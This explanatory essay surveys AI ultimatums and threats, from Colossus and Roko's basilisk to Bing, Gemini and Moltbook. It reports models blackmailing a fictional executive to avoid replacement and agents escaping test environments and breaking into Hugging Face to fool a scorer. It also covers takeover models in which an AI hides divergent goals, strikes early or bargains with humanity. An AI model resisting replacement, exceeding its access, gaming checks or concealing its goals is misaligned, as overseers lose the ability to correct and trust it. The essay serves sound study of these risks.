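The computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) wants obedience, which is harder to get by threats. In the 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States gives Colossus control of its nuclear missiles so that no frightened or angry person can launch them. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and the two begin to exchange information. When the governments cut the connection, the computers demand that they restore it, and each fires a missile at the other's country. The governments give in within minutes. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but its own missile destroys a Siberian oil complex and a nearby town.

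The missiles are like the second driver's car. The computers have already launched them, and the governments have a few minutes to stop them by complying. The interception shows that compliance can save lives, though it came too late for the Siberian town.

Colossus later addresses the world as "the voice of World Control". It offers peace on its own terms and says, "Obey me and live, or disobey and die." Officials have been secretly disabling its missiles, so it detonates two warheads in their silos as a lesson, killing thousands. It then promises an end to famine, overpopulation and disease, and says its designer, Charles Forbin, will supervise the building of even better machines.

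So Colossus needs people, but unlike the pirate it doesn't have to kill the person whose help it wants. It can destroy one place at a time and leave plenty of survivors to learn from the example. Its promise to spare the obedient is also fairly believable, because it was built to prevent war and it wants a workforce. Only *c* in the inequality remains in dispute. Colossus says that humans will lose only their pride and will come to accept its rule out of self-interest, but Forbin says in the film's last line that he never will.

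His refusal is easy to admire but hard to justify by weighing the outcomes, unless he thinks obedience is nearly as bad as death or that the promise will not last. He has more reason to doubt the promise, because Colossus needs Forbin to build its successors, and nobody knows whether they will need him. Any leverage people have comes from the work Colossus still wants from them. Researchers who model takeovers also study whether humans and AI systems could strike a real bargain.

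### Kaczynski's offer

In 1995 two American newspapers had to answer a real ultimatum. An unidentified bomber, whom investigators called the Unabomber, had killed three people and injured 23 others since 1978. He was Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who lived in a cabin in Montana. In April he wrote to the New York Times, offering to stop if a major publication printed a long manuscript. In June he sent the manuscript to the Times and the Washington Post and gave them three months to publish it. *Industrial Society and Its Future* runs to about 35,000 words and argues that the industrial system is destroying human freedom and that people should bring it down. It is a founding text of anti-technology extremism, and some later attackers have admired it.

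All three parts of an ultimatum were there. After seventeen years of bombs, his threat to kill again if the papers refused was credible. His promise was much less certain. He offered to give up only terrorism, which he defined as attacks intended to injure or kill, and reserved the right to sabotage property. That same June he had threatened to blow up an airliner, which disrupted flights and mail in California, and then said the threat was a prank.

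Terrorists often have this difficulty. The political scientist Max Abrahms, whose work Cebul and colleagues discuss, calls it a credibility paradox because the acts that make a terrorist's threats believable also make his promises harder to believe. People who see extreme violence assume that the attacker's aims are extreme too, and doubt that a concession will satisfy him.

Arthur Sulzberger Jr., the publisher of the Times, reasoned that if the bomber stopped killing, publishing would have been well worth it, and if he didn't, the papers would have lost little more than the newsprint. In the inequality, *c* was so low that publishing made sense even if the bomber's promise was doubtful. The FBI also thought a reader might recognise the writer. Attorney General Janet Reno and the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, recommended publication.

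Critics thought publication would do much more harm. If killing people could get a manifesto into a national newspaper, others might kill to get theirs published. The papers would also let a murderer, and then the government, decide what they printed. Sulzberger replied that the case was unusual and that the Times would go on refusing ordinary threats. This was reasonable, but any editor who gives in to a threat has a motive to call the case unusual.

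The Post printed the whole text on 19 September 1995, and the two papers shared the cost. Kaczynski's sister-in-law, Linda Patrik, had already suspected him, and his brother David recognised ideas and phrases from family letters when he read the manifesto. The family contacted the FBI early in 1996, and agents arrested Kaczynski in April. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and spent the rest of his life in prison.

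No bombs arrived between publication and the arrest, but this is weak evidence that he meant to keep his promise. The interval was less than seven months, and he had once gone six years without an attack. Agents also found a finished bomb in his cabin. Publishing worked because it gave investigators information, so complying arguably helped them. That doesn't make complying a good general rule, because few people who send threats also send 35,000 words in a style that their relatives will recognise.

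### Roko's basilisk

Kaczynski at least existed when he made his threat. In July 2010 a user named Roko described a threat from an AI that nobody had built, in a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. His readers called it Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it, because the supposed danger applied only to people who had heard the argument. It needs roughly these premises:

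- A superintelligent AI that wants to do good will probably exist one day.
- Because people die every day that it doesn't exist, it will want people in the past to have hurried to build it.
- It will be able to work out how those people thought, in enough detail to simulate them.
- It will punish simulations of the people who knew about the argument and didn't help, because the expectation of punishment could have made them help.
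- People have reason to fear this punishment as if it were their own, perhaps because they can't be sure that they aren't the simulations.

If all of this is true, the reader has received an ultimatum: help build the AI before somebody else does, or suffer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it famous. He later said that he had not believed the argument but didn't want people spreading an idea they themselves thought might be harmful.

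The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. By the time the AI exists, people have either helped or not, and torturing a simulation won't change what they did. Punishing them would waste computing power. To avoid this problem, the argument relies on an unusual view of rational choice, in which an agent should follow whatever policy it would have been best for others to predict. On that view, the AI might punish people who didn't help because predicting the punishment would have led people to help.

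Even then, the inequality gives little reason to obey. Someone might build an AI that punished people for helping to create a rival, or one that punished people for creating it. Nobody knows which of these machines is more likely, so there is no good reason to think *q* is greater than *r*. Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case he exists, has the same weakness, since a different god might punish them for that belief.

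A more ambitious reply is to refuse such threats as a policy. A threat is useful only if it might change what someone does, so an AI that could predict people's behaviour would have no reason to threaten a person it knew would refuse. Governments reason in a similar way about ransoms. Cebul and colleagues cite the United States' reputation for not negotiating with groups that take its citizens hostage, which should make Americans less attractive targets for kidnappers.

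A policy of refusing threats works only if the threatener knows about it and believes it. Kidnappers who haven't heard of it will still take hostages, and some of the hostages will die. It also doesn't deter someone who punishes for pleasure, or an automatic system like Klaatu's robots. The refuser also has a commitment problem. Promising defiance is easy before any threat arrives, but when a real bomb is in the post, giving in may be the better choice, and a good predictor would know whether he would change his mind.

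The policy also needs a definition of a threat, which is hard to give. Pauly points out that "you must pay your taxes" means the state will punish people who don't. Someone who refused every demand backed by a penalty would soon be in conflict with the tax office, the police and his landlord. The Zizians, a small group with roots in the same online community, made refusing threats a rule for how they lived.

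The risk of extinction further weakens the case for refusal. A government that lets a hostage die may protect other citizens from later kidnappings, so its policy can be justified even if the hostage dies. If humanity refuses an ultimatum and the machines carry out their threat, nobody is left to protect. A policy of refusal would therefore be worth adopting only if it had a good chance of stopping the machines from making the threat.

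## Threats against humanity written by AI systems

Chatbots have written threats to real people, and in early 2026 an AI agent posted a manifesto calling for human extinction. An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as browsing the web or running code. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of threats, so any of them can produce one. Readers can't tell from the wording alone whether a threat is fiction, a malfunction or a sign of danger.

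### Three tests

Anyone who comes across such a message can ask three things about it:

- Who caused the text? A person may have typed it, asked a model for it, or steered a conversation towards it.
- Does the aim persist? If a system really has a hostile aim, the aim should turn up in other conversations, in other words, and when nobody has raised the subject.
- Can the system act on the threat, and does it?

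In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander similarly leaves it to philosophers to decide whether AI systems care about what they write, and asks whether their posts have real causes and effects.

A message can pass one test and fail the others. If a novelist asks a model for a murderous speech, the speech fails the first test, whatever the model can do. If a system that could only chat had a persistent hostile aim, it might not endanger many people, but its developers would have good reason not to give it access to anything else.

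### Bing and Gemini

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023. One user, a student named Marvin von Hagen, had published the chatbot's confidential instructions. When he asked for its opinion of him, it found his posts online, called him a threat and wrote, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first." In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it wrote that it wanted to be free and alive, and later urged him to leave his wife.

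Roose had steered the conversation by asking the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. Von Hagen's question was much more neutral, and other testers got hostile replies too, so leading questions don't fully explain the hostility. Conversation length also mattered. Microsoft said very long conversations could confuse the chatbot, and it became much tamer after the company limited them to five questions each. The chatbot could search the web and write replies, but it had no means of hurting von Hagen.

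In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini chatbot for homework about the problems of ageing adults when it told him that he was a burden on society and ended, "Please die. Please." Google called the reply nonsensical and said that it broke company policy and that the company had acted to prevent similar ones. Nothing in the transcript he shared looks like a request for abuse, so the model probably produced the message without being asked for it. However, a single reply can't show that the model had a lasting aim, and Gemini had no means of killing him.

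The message wasn't an ultimatum either, because it gave the student no way to be spared. It might still have been dangerous, since the student told reporters that someone who read it alone and in a bad state of mind might have acted on it. A system that can only write can do harm if a reader acts on its words, and the third test has to allow for that.

### The Moltbook manifesto

Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. An agent named "Evil" posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE". According to The Express Tribune's *Moltbook*, the manifesto called humans a failure and had four articles, the third titled "The Final Deletion". It offered humanity no terms, like the Robots' leaflets in *R.U.R.* The post got tens of thousands of upvotes but few replies, one of which mocked it as edgy.

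Nobody can be sure who wrote the manifesto. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz found that he could pose as any agent on the site and edit any post, and he told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or a person. Wiz also found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, so the upvotes are poor evidence that many agents agreed with the manifesto.

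Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much people had steered the agents. Moltbook's agents normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. An agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who tells it to post will make the intervals less regular. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give well over 1.

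Li classified agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were in between. The first anti-human post in the data came from an agent that scored 0.88, between the two thresholds. This agent may not have been "Evil".

Li nevertheless attributes the anti-human posts mostly to people, because the share of such posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after a security breach shut the site for 44 hours and owners had to log their agents in again. This was the steepest fall among the six viral themes Li traced. Li also found 118 identical posts with the slogan "No more humans", all from accounts with very irregular timing.

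This is suggestive, but the method has weaknesses. Anti-human posts may have become rarer because people tired of the joke. Timing also can't show who chose the content. An owner could write hatred of humanity into an agent's personality file and leave it to post on schedule, and the method would count those posts as autonomous. Li's main check on the method is the shutdown, but the paper's two descriptions of it are hard to reconcile, since the human-influenced agents came back first in one passage and the scheduled ones did in another.

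Hostile posts were unusual, whoever wrote them. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and found 21 times as much pro-human sentiment as anti-human. People who followed the story through screenshots would have got a different impression, and Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were fake. Tech Brew (2026) thought that any version of the site would probably have produced a manifesto like this one, because people have written so many stories about robots taking over the world.

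The manifesto therefore does badly on all three tests. People may well have prompted or written it, the theme faded within days, and agents would have needed much more than forum accounts to carry it out.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment in which a model could act on its threat within a simulation. The study, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In its best-known scenario, a model ran an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to replace the model at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

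Nobody told the models to use the affair, but most of them often did. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, blackmailing the executive in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a typical message, the model threatened to expose the affair unless Johnson cancelled the replacement. This was an ultimatum in form, and credible within the story because the model could send the emails.

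Critics usually object that the researchers contrived the result. The scenario presented the model with a threat to itself and knowledge of an affair it could use against the man responsible, and left it few other ways to stop him. A model trained on stories might well conclude that the affair was mentioned because it was meant to be used. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

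The Jerusalem Post reports that the models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote that it believed the scenario, and 7% of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This makes the high rates harder to dismiss as play-acting, but it isn't decisive, because what a model writes about its beliefs may not explain what it does.

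Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to The Next Web (2026). Some of the improvement over earlier models could come from newer models being better at recognising a famous test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very like the test cut blackmail sharply but didn't improve behaviour on a separate set of checks.

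Anthropic had more encouraging results with another method, which trained a model on a small set of conversations where it advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. The model had no email account to misuse in these conversations, yet its rate of harmful behaviour in the company scenarios fell to zero. Because the training differed so much from the test, the model is less likely to have simply learnt the right answer to it.

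### Whether hostile stories make hostile models

Anthropic thinks the models learned blackmail from what people have written about AI. A language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and then post-training, in which developers shape it into an assistant. The pretraining text includes many scenes in which people try to switch off an intelligent machine, and in a lot of them the machine lies or kills to survive. When a user tells the model that it is an AI and is about to be replaced, the most natural continuation may be what HAL 9000 would do. On this hypothesis, the model can make threats without any grievance or fear of death, because it is repeating a pattern from its training text.

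In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). In a technical post quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company wrote that Claude most likely learned the behaviour from science fiction. Anthropic also found that fictional stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, cut the harmful behaviour by more than a factor of three.

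However, a remedy that works doesn't prove what caused the problem. The ethical advice conversations worked at least as well as the stories about AI. Anthropic also admitted that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. So even if novelists supplied the idea, the company chose the training text and released the model without removing the behaviour.

The most direct evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by commercial standards. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained after a filter had removed most discussion of AI and of sinister machines such as HAL, about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more were trained on the ordinary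 text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with one harmful and one acceptable answer. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not in the second, which tested whether any effect would spread. These are the shares of harmful answers before post-training:

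| Text about AI in the training data | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it lasted through post-training. Afterwards, the model trained on them gave harmful answers 9% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

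The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. The added documents raised the rate of harmful answers only from 45% to 51% on the questions they covered, and not at all on the others. A model that guessed would give the harmful answer half the time, so both figures are close to guessing. After post-training, the model trained on documents about harmful AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour that its training data showed clearly, though they report that other ways of adding the documents had a lasting bad effect.

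Removing text about AI made a bigger difference, but the experiment can't show that fiction was responsible, because the filter also removed news and safety research, and the artificial documents included papers and lectures as well as film plots. If descriptions of hostile AI do make models worse, detailed research on how an AI might deceive its developers may be as much to blame as *The Terminator*. The models also only picked answers to questions, which is very different from choosing to blackmail someone. For developers, adding good examples seems to work better than removing bad ones.

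### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into a real company without threatening anyone. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing them, with reduced safeguards, on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym.

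METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate AI agents that were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

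The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, which the benchmark's designers had included by mistake. The agents had soon found a way to get the answers improperly, but they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers reached by cheating. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. METR believes OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

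METR analysed 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest and found that 97 of them were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. These numbers are rough. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more text than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it and didn't check the classification of motives in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack.

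On the first test, no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people had set the impossible tasks and reduced the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents also gave each other assignments, and a researcher told METR that their training had taught them to collaborate in some cases. The aim persisted for days across hundreds of agents, longer than any chatbot in the earlier cases stayed hostile, and the agents acted on it in the real world.

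Only one of the five elements of the uprising story, the machines' unity, was clearly present. The agents called one another peers and wrote about helping "the collective", but METR describes no grievance against humanity and no declared rebellion. Unlike HAL, some agents gave up their own chance of passing, or risked crashing for good, so that others could learn something about the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, although they often tried to get past automated checks. METR also searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

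A system trained never to blackmail anyone might still do something like this. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, in which its agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks.

Press accounts of the intrusion mostly avoided the language of rebellion, but some were misleading in other ways. In July, Fortune (2026) ran the heading "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". METR's report, published four weeks later, contradicts this. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it judged this manipulative.

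The Decoder wrote that the agents broke in "to steal solutions". That was true of many, since 89 of the 100 had an interest in solutions or other agents' work, but even more wanted to fool the scorer. Locking away the answers would prevent theft, but it wouldn't have stopped agents that already had answers and wanted to learn how to make them look honest.

Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but he was not talking about its models. OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That is fair if the goal was to measure what the models could do by the permitted method. However, the agents persistently pursued a passing score and ignored the limits on how they could get it.

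## How risk researchers model an AI takeover

Researchers who model an AI takeover ask what a system can do, what goals it has picked up in training, and whether people could stop it in time. They don't expect it to have a grievance or make demands, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did neither. Most of their work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable tasks. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) stresses that this definition covers only what a system can do. An AGI therefore needn't be conscious or able to feel anything, including hatred.

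### The argument in four steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out, premise by premise, an argument that already lay behind much of the concern about AI. He gave each premise a probability, so a reader who disagrees can say exactly where. He also put less weight than some earlier writers on AI systems that improve themselves at great speed, or on a single system that comes to dominate the world. In shortened form, the argument goes like this:

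1. Companies will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, military strategy and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with what people want.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so some of these systems will seek it.
4. People will fail to correct or stop them in time, and will lose power over their own future for good.

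The main objection to the first step is that such systems are a long way off. Salib and Goldstein cite the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks AGI could take decades, and a survey of thousands of AI researchers whose combined forecast was a 50% chance of AGI by 2047. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Sam Altman, whose company sells AI models, says that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". A later date would give people more time to prepare, but it wouldn't make the step false. A better objection is that skill alone wouldn't give a system power, because it would still need money, machines and people willing to follow its instructions.

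Goldstein's 2025 paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* supports the second step with the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot trained to be friendly that soon produced racist and sexist posts. This example is weak, because it shows only that developers can fail to control what a system writes. The paper's other reason is stronger. Developers don't write goals into a modern AI system but reward certain behaviour during training. The reward may not quite match what they want, or the system may learn something that fits their wishes in training but not elsewhere. The argument requires only that some systems go wrong, so it isn't refuted if developers are getting better at this. Anthropic's newer models no longer blackmail anyone in the company's test, but that result shows only how they behave in the test.

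Researchers call the third step instrumental convergence. A system whose goal was to cure a disease would have the same reasons as the pi machine to gather computers and avoid being switched off. But seeking power isn't always worthwhile. An oil company might make more money if it overthrew the government that taxes it, but oil companies rarely try, because they would probably fail and could lose everything. A system with a modest or short-term goal might have no use for extra power. So the step is most plausible for systems that carry out long and ambitious plans, and Salib and Goldstein argue that every leading AI company is trying to build such systems.

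One objection to the fourth step is that small failures should come before large ones, and developers can retrain or switch off a system that misbehaves. This is probably the most hopeful of the objections, but it assumes that the system will not hide its faults and that developers will recognise a warning and act on it. OpenAI missed several warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion.

All four steps have to be true, so doubts about each one add up quickly. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. If each has a 50% chance, the combined chance is about 6%. Two people who find every step plausible can therefore still disagree widely about the conclusion. In a 2023 survey that Salib and Goldstein cite, AI researchers put the chance of a loss of control that ends in extinction or something similarly bad at about 19%, but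 nobody has a track record of forecasting such events.

Carlsmith's argument also leads to humanity permanently losing power, rather than to extinction. He needs a further premise that this loss would itself be an existential catastrophe, using Ord's definition of the term, which covers more than extinction.

### Why a capable system would keep quiet

A company has good reason to replace an AI system whose goals differ even partly from its own. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40%. It is worth much less to the owner than a system with 80% overlap, so the owner will want to switch it off or retrain it. If the system understands this, it does best to behave like the 80% system for as long as it can be switched off, and to avoid issuing an ultimatum, which would reveal that its goals differ.

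To do this, the system has to know something about its own position. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as one precondition of the takeover argument that some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues as a sign that models may already hide their goals during safety tests. Evidence from real incidents is more mixed, since METR found few signs of hiding from people in the Hugging Face attack.

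Hiding has drawbacks, too. A system that hides has to spend most of its time doing its assigned work, and people will trust it even less if they catch it. It may also run out of time. If its developer plans to replace it in six months, a ten-year plan is useless unless the replacement shares its goals.

Bargaining would suit an AI system better if it would probably lose a fight but had something people wanted or could do serious damage. Goldstein limits his analysis to a middle range of power because a much weaker system could do little harm and a vastly stronger one would have no need to negotiate with people. A machine that could easily carry out the threat "submit or be destroyed" would therefore have little reason to make it, unless it still needed human workers, as Colossus did.

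### The price of peace

Goldstein borrows his model of conflict from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states ever go to war. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some deal that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose that AI and humanity are competing for resources worth 1 in total, and the winner of a war would take all of them. Let

- *p* be AI's chance of winning;
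- *a* be what the war would cost AI;
- *h* be what the war would cost humans.

AI can expect *p* − *a* from a war, so it will reject any smaller share. Humans can expect 1 − *p* − *h*, so they will reject any deal that gives AI more than *p* + *h*. Peace is possible if AI's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *h*. If *p* is 0.3 and each side's costs are 0.1, that range is 0.2 to 0.4.

In Goldstein's own version, the only loss is the fraction of resources that war destroys, whichever side wins. If AI has a 0.3 chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, the range is 0.24 to 0.44, much the same as before.

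The range is *a* + *h* wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. It can also make the deal much worse for the side with more to lose. If the damage to humans from war, *h*, is 0.7, then *p* + *h* is 1, and they would hand over everything rather than fight. As with the compliance inequality, handing over everything makes sense only if the other side then leaves people alone.

Wars happen anyway. According to the LessWrong post *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?*, Fearon's two main explanations are that states have private information about their strength and reason to misrepresent it, and that they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually bad between AI and humans.

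The first problem is information. Suppose humans think AI's chance of winning is 0.3, but AI thinks it is 0.6. With the same costs as before, humans will offer at most 0.4 and AI will demand at least 0.5, so no deal is possible. In general, bargaining fails when the two sides are so optimistic about their own chances that their estimates of *p* differ by more than *a* + *h*.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect a gap like this. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. There has never been a war between humans and AI, so neither side could judge its chances from an earlier one. Biological and chemical weapons might not work against software. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many will assume that AI can never be more than a docile tool. Someone who thinks AI has no chance of winning sets *p* at zero and won't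 offer it more than *h*, which is 0.1 in the example.

A deal would be harder to reach with an AI system that had concealed its abilities. To get good terms, the system would have to show people what it could do. But a demonstration might also show them how to defend themselves, or persuade them to switch it off while they still could.

### Promises and early strikes

Even if both sides agree on the odds, they may fight because the odds are about to change. Suppose the resources are worth 1 every year, and AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.8 after the first year. From then on, AI could expect 0.7 a year from a war, so it would leave humans at most 0.3. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.6 a year, which is their 0.7 chance of winning minus the cost of 0.1. (This assumes that the winner keeps everything and that the damage lasts.)

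Peace is still better for humans over a short period if AI is generous at the start. If it takes nothing in the first year, humans can get up to 1.3 from peace over two years, compared with 1.2 from war. Over three years, they can get up to 1.6 from peace and 1.8 from war. Over ten years, the figures are 3.7 and 6, so humans have a stronger reason to strike early the further ahead they look.

This war would be bad for AI too, which could expect only 0.2 a year from it. Both sides would be better off if AI promised to take 0.3 a year forever, leaving humans 0.7. But humans know that once AI's chance of winning had risen to 0.8, it could get more by fighting, so they can't rely on the promise unless AI can bind itself to it. AI might also foresee that humans have a reason to strike first, so it might attack before they do or hide that it is getting stronger.

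States have behaved like this. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. He expects AI's power to grow faster than any state's has. More data and computing power make AI systems more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI may speed up its own development. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies the same reasoning to rival governments. A country that expected another to build a superintelligence first might attack before the system was finished.

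Some obvious compromises between humans and AI would change the balance of power, such as AI accepting a reliable off-switch, which would weaken it, or humans letting it improve itself, which would strengthen it. The side that concedes would then be less able to enforce the rest of the agreement.

Goldstein fears that a war between humans and AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities, or stop at a river or a coastline, because both sides have similar things to lose and can recognise the same boundary. AI systems might have no cities, civilians or territory, and their data centres might be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI its own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. This would also give AI a base, which seems a large risk to take for a clearer border.

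The model doesn't estimate how likely a war is, because nobody can measure *p*. It also treats AI as one side in a conflict. Goldstein says this side could be a single system, a swarm of copies or a loose alliance, but the looser the alliance, the harder it would be for anyone to make a promise on its behalf.

### Legal rights for AI

Goldstein suggests several ways to make peace more likely, including measuring AI's abilities better and limiting how fast those abilities grow. He and Salib, a law professor, have worked out another in detail, which is to give AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have.

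AI systems are currently property, and their owners can switch them off or retrain them. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts humans and AGIs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening an AGI with legal penalties wouldn't help much, because a system that already expects its owner to switch it off has little left to lose. As AI became more capable, people also couldn't credibly promise to respect a right not to be switched off, and humans would lose whatever AI gained from it.

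Salib and Goldstein propose that AGIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They have ordinary deals in mind, such as people giving an AI system computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. A single contract in which the two sides agreed not to destroy each other couldn't be enforced, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. Ordinary deals would each benefit both sides, and if the two sides expected to make billions more of them, they would lose more from a war than they could gain. An AGI with property would also have something that a court could take away, so the law could start to impose duties on it.

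This depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they will because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. If an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, it can gain by paying a person $20 an hour to inspect buildings, even if it would do the inspections better. But software can be copied, and if the system can run another copy of itself for less than $20 an hour, it won't hire the person. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that human work will pay enough to live on, or that AI will value it more than the land and electricity that people use.

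Rights could also speed up the shift in power that makes early strikes attractive. A system that can own property can buy more computers, which raises its chance of winning a later war. Trade also doesn't always prevent war. Salib and Goldstein say that trade may explain why economically interdependent countries fight less, but Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Contracts between people work partly because a court can enforce them against either side, and it isn't clear who would enforce a contract against a system stronger than the state.

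Salib and Goldstein admit that these rights are "not a panacea" and that conflict could still break out in many ways. Their proposal is most convincing for the period when AI is strong enough to be dangerous but still depends on people and their courts, and less convincing if AI no longer depends on either.

### Could AI kill everyone?

These models mostly assume that AI could do enormous harm if it fought. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous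 and spread out.

The team looked at three routes:

- Nuclear war would probably not be enough. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive and might rebuild.
- A pandemic was a plausible threat, but a very difficult one to carry through. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. AI would have to find a way to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
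- Ordinary climate change would leave some places where people could live. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but AI would have to arrange their production on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that for any of these to work, AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after human society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks somebody could build such a system, perhaps even by accident, and that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. The Sociable reported that the team had found AI unlikely, for now, to wipe out humanity on its own.

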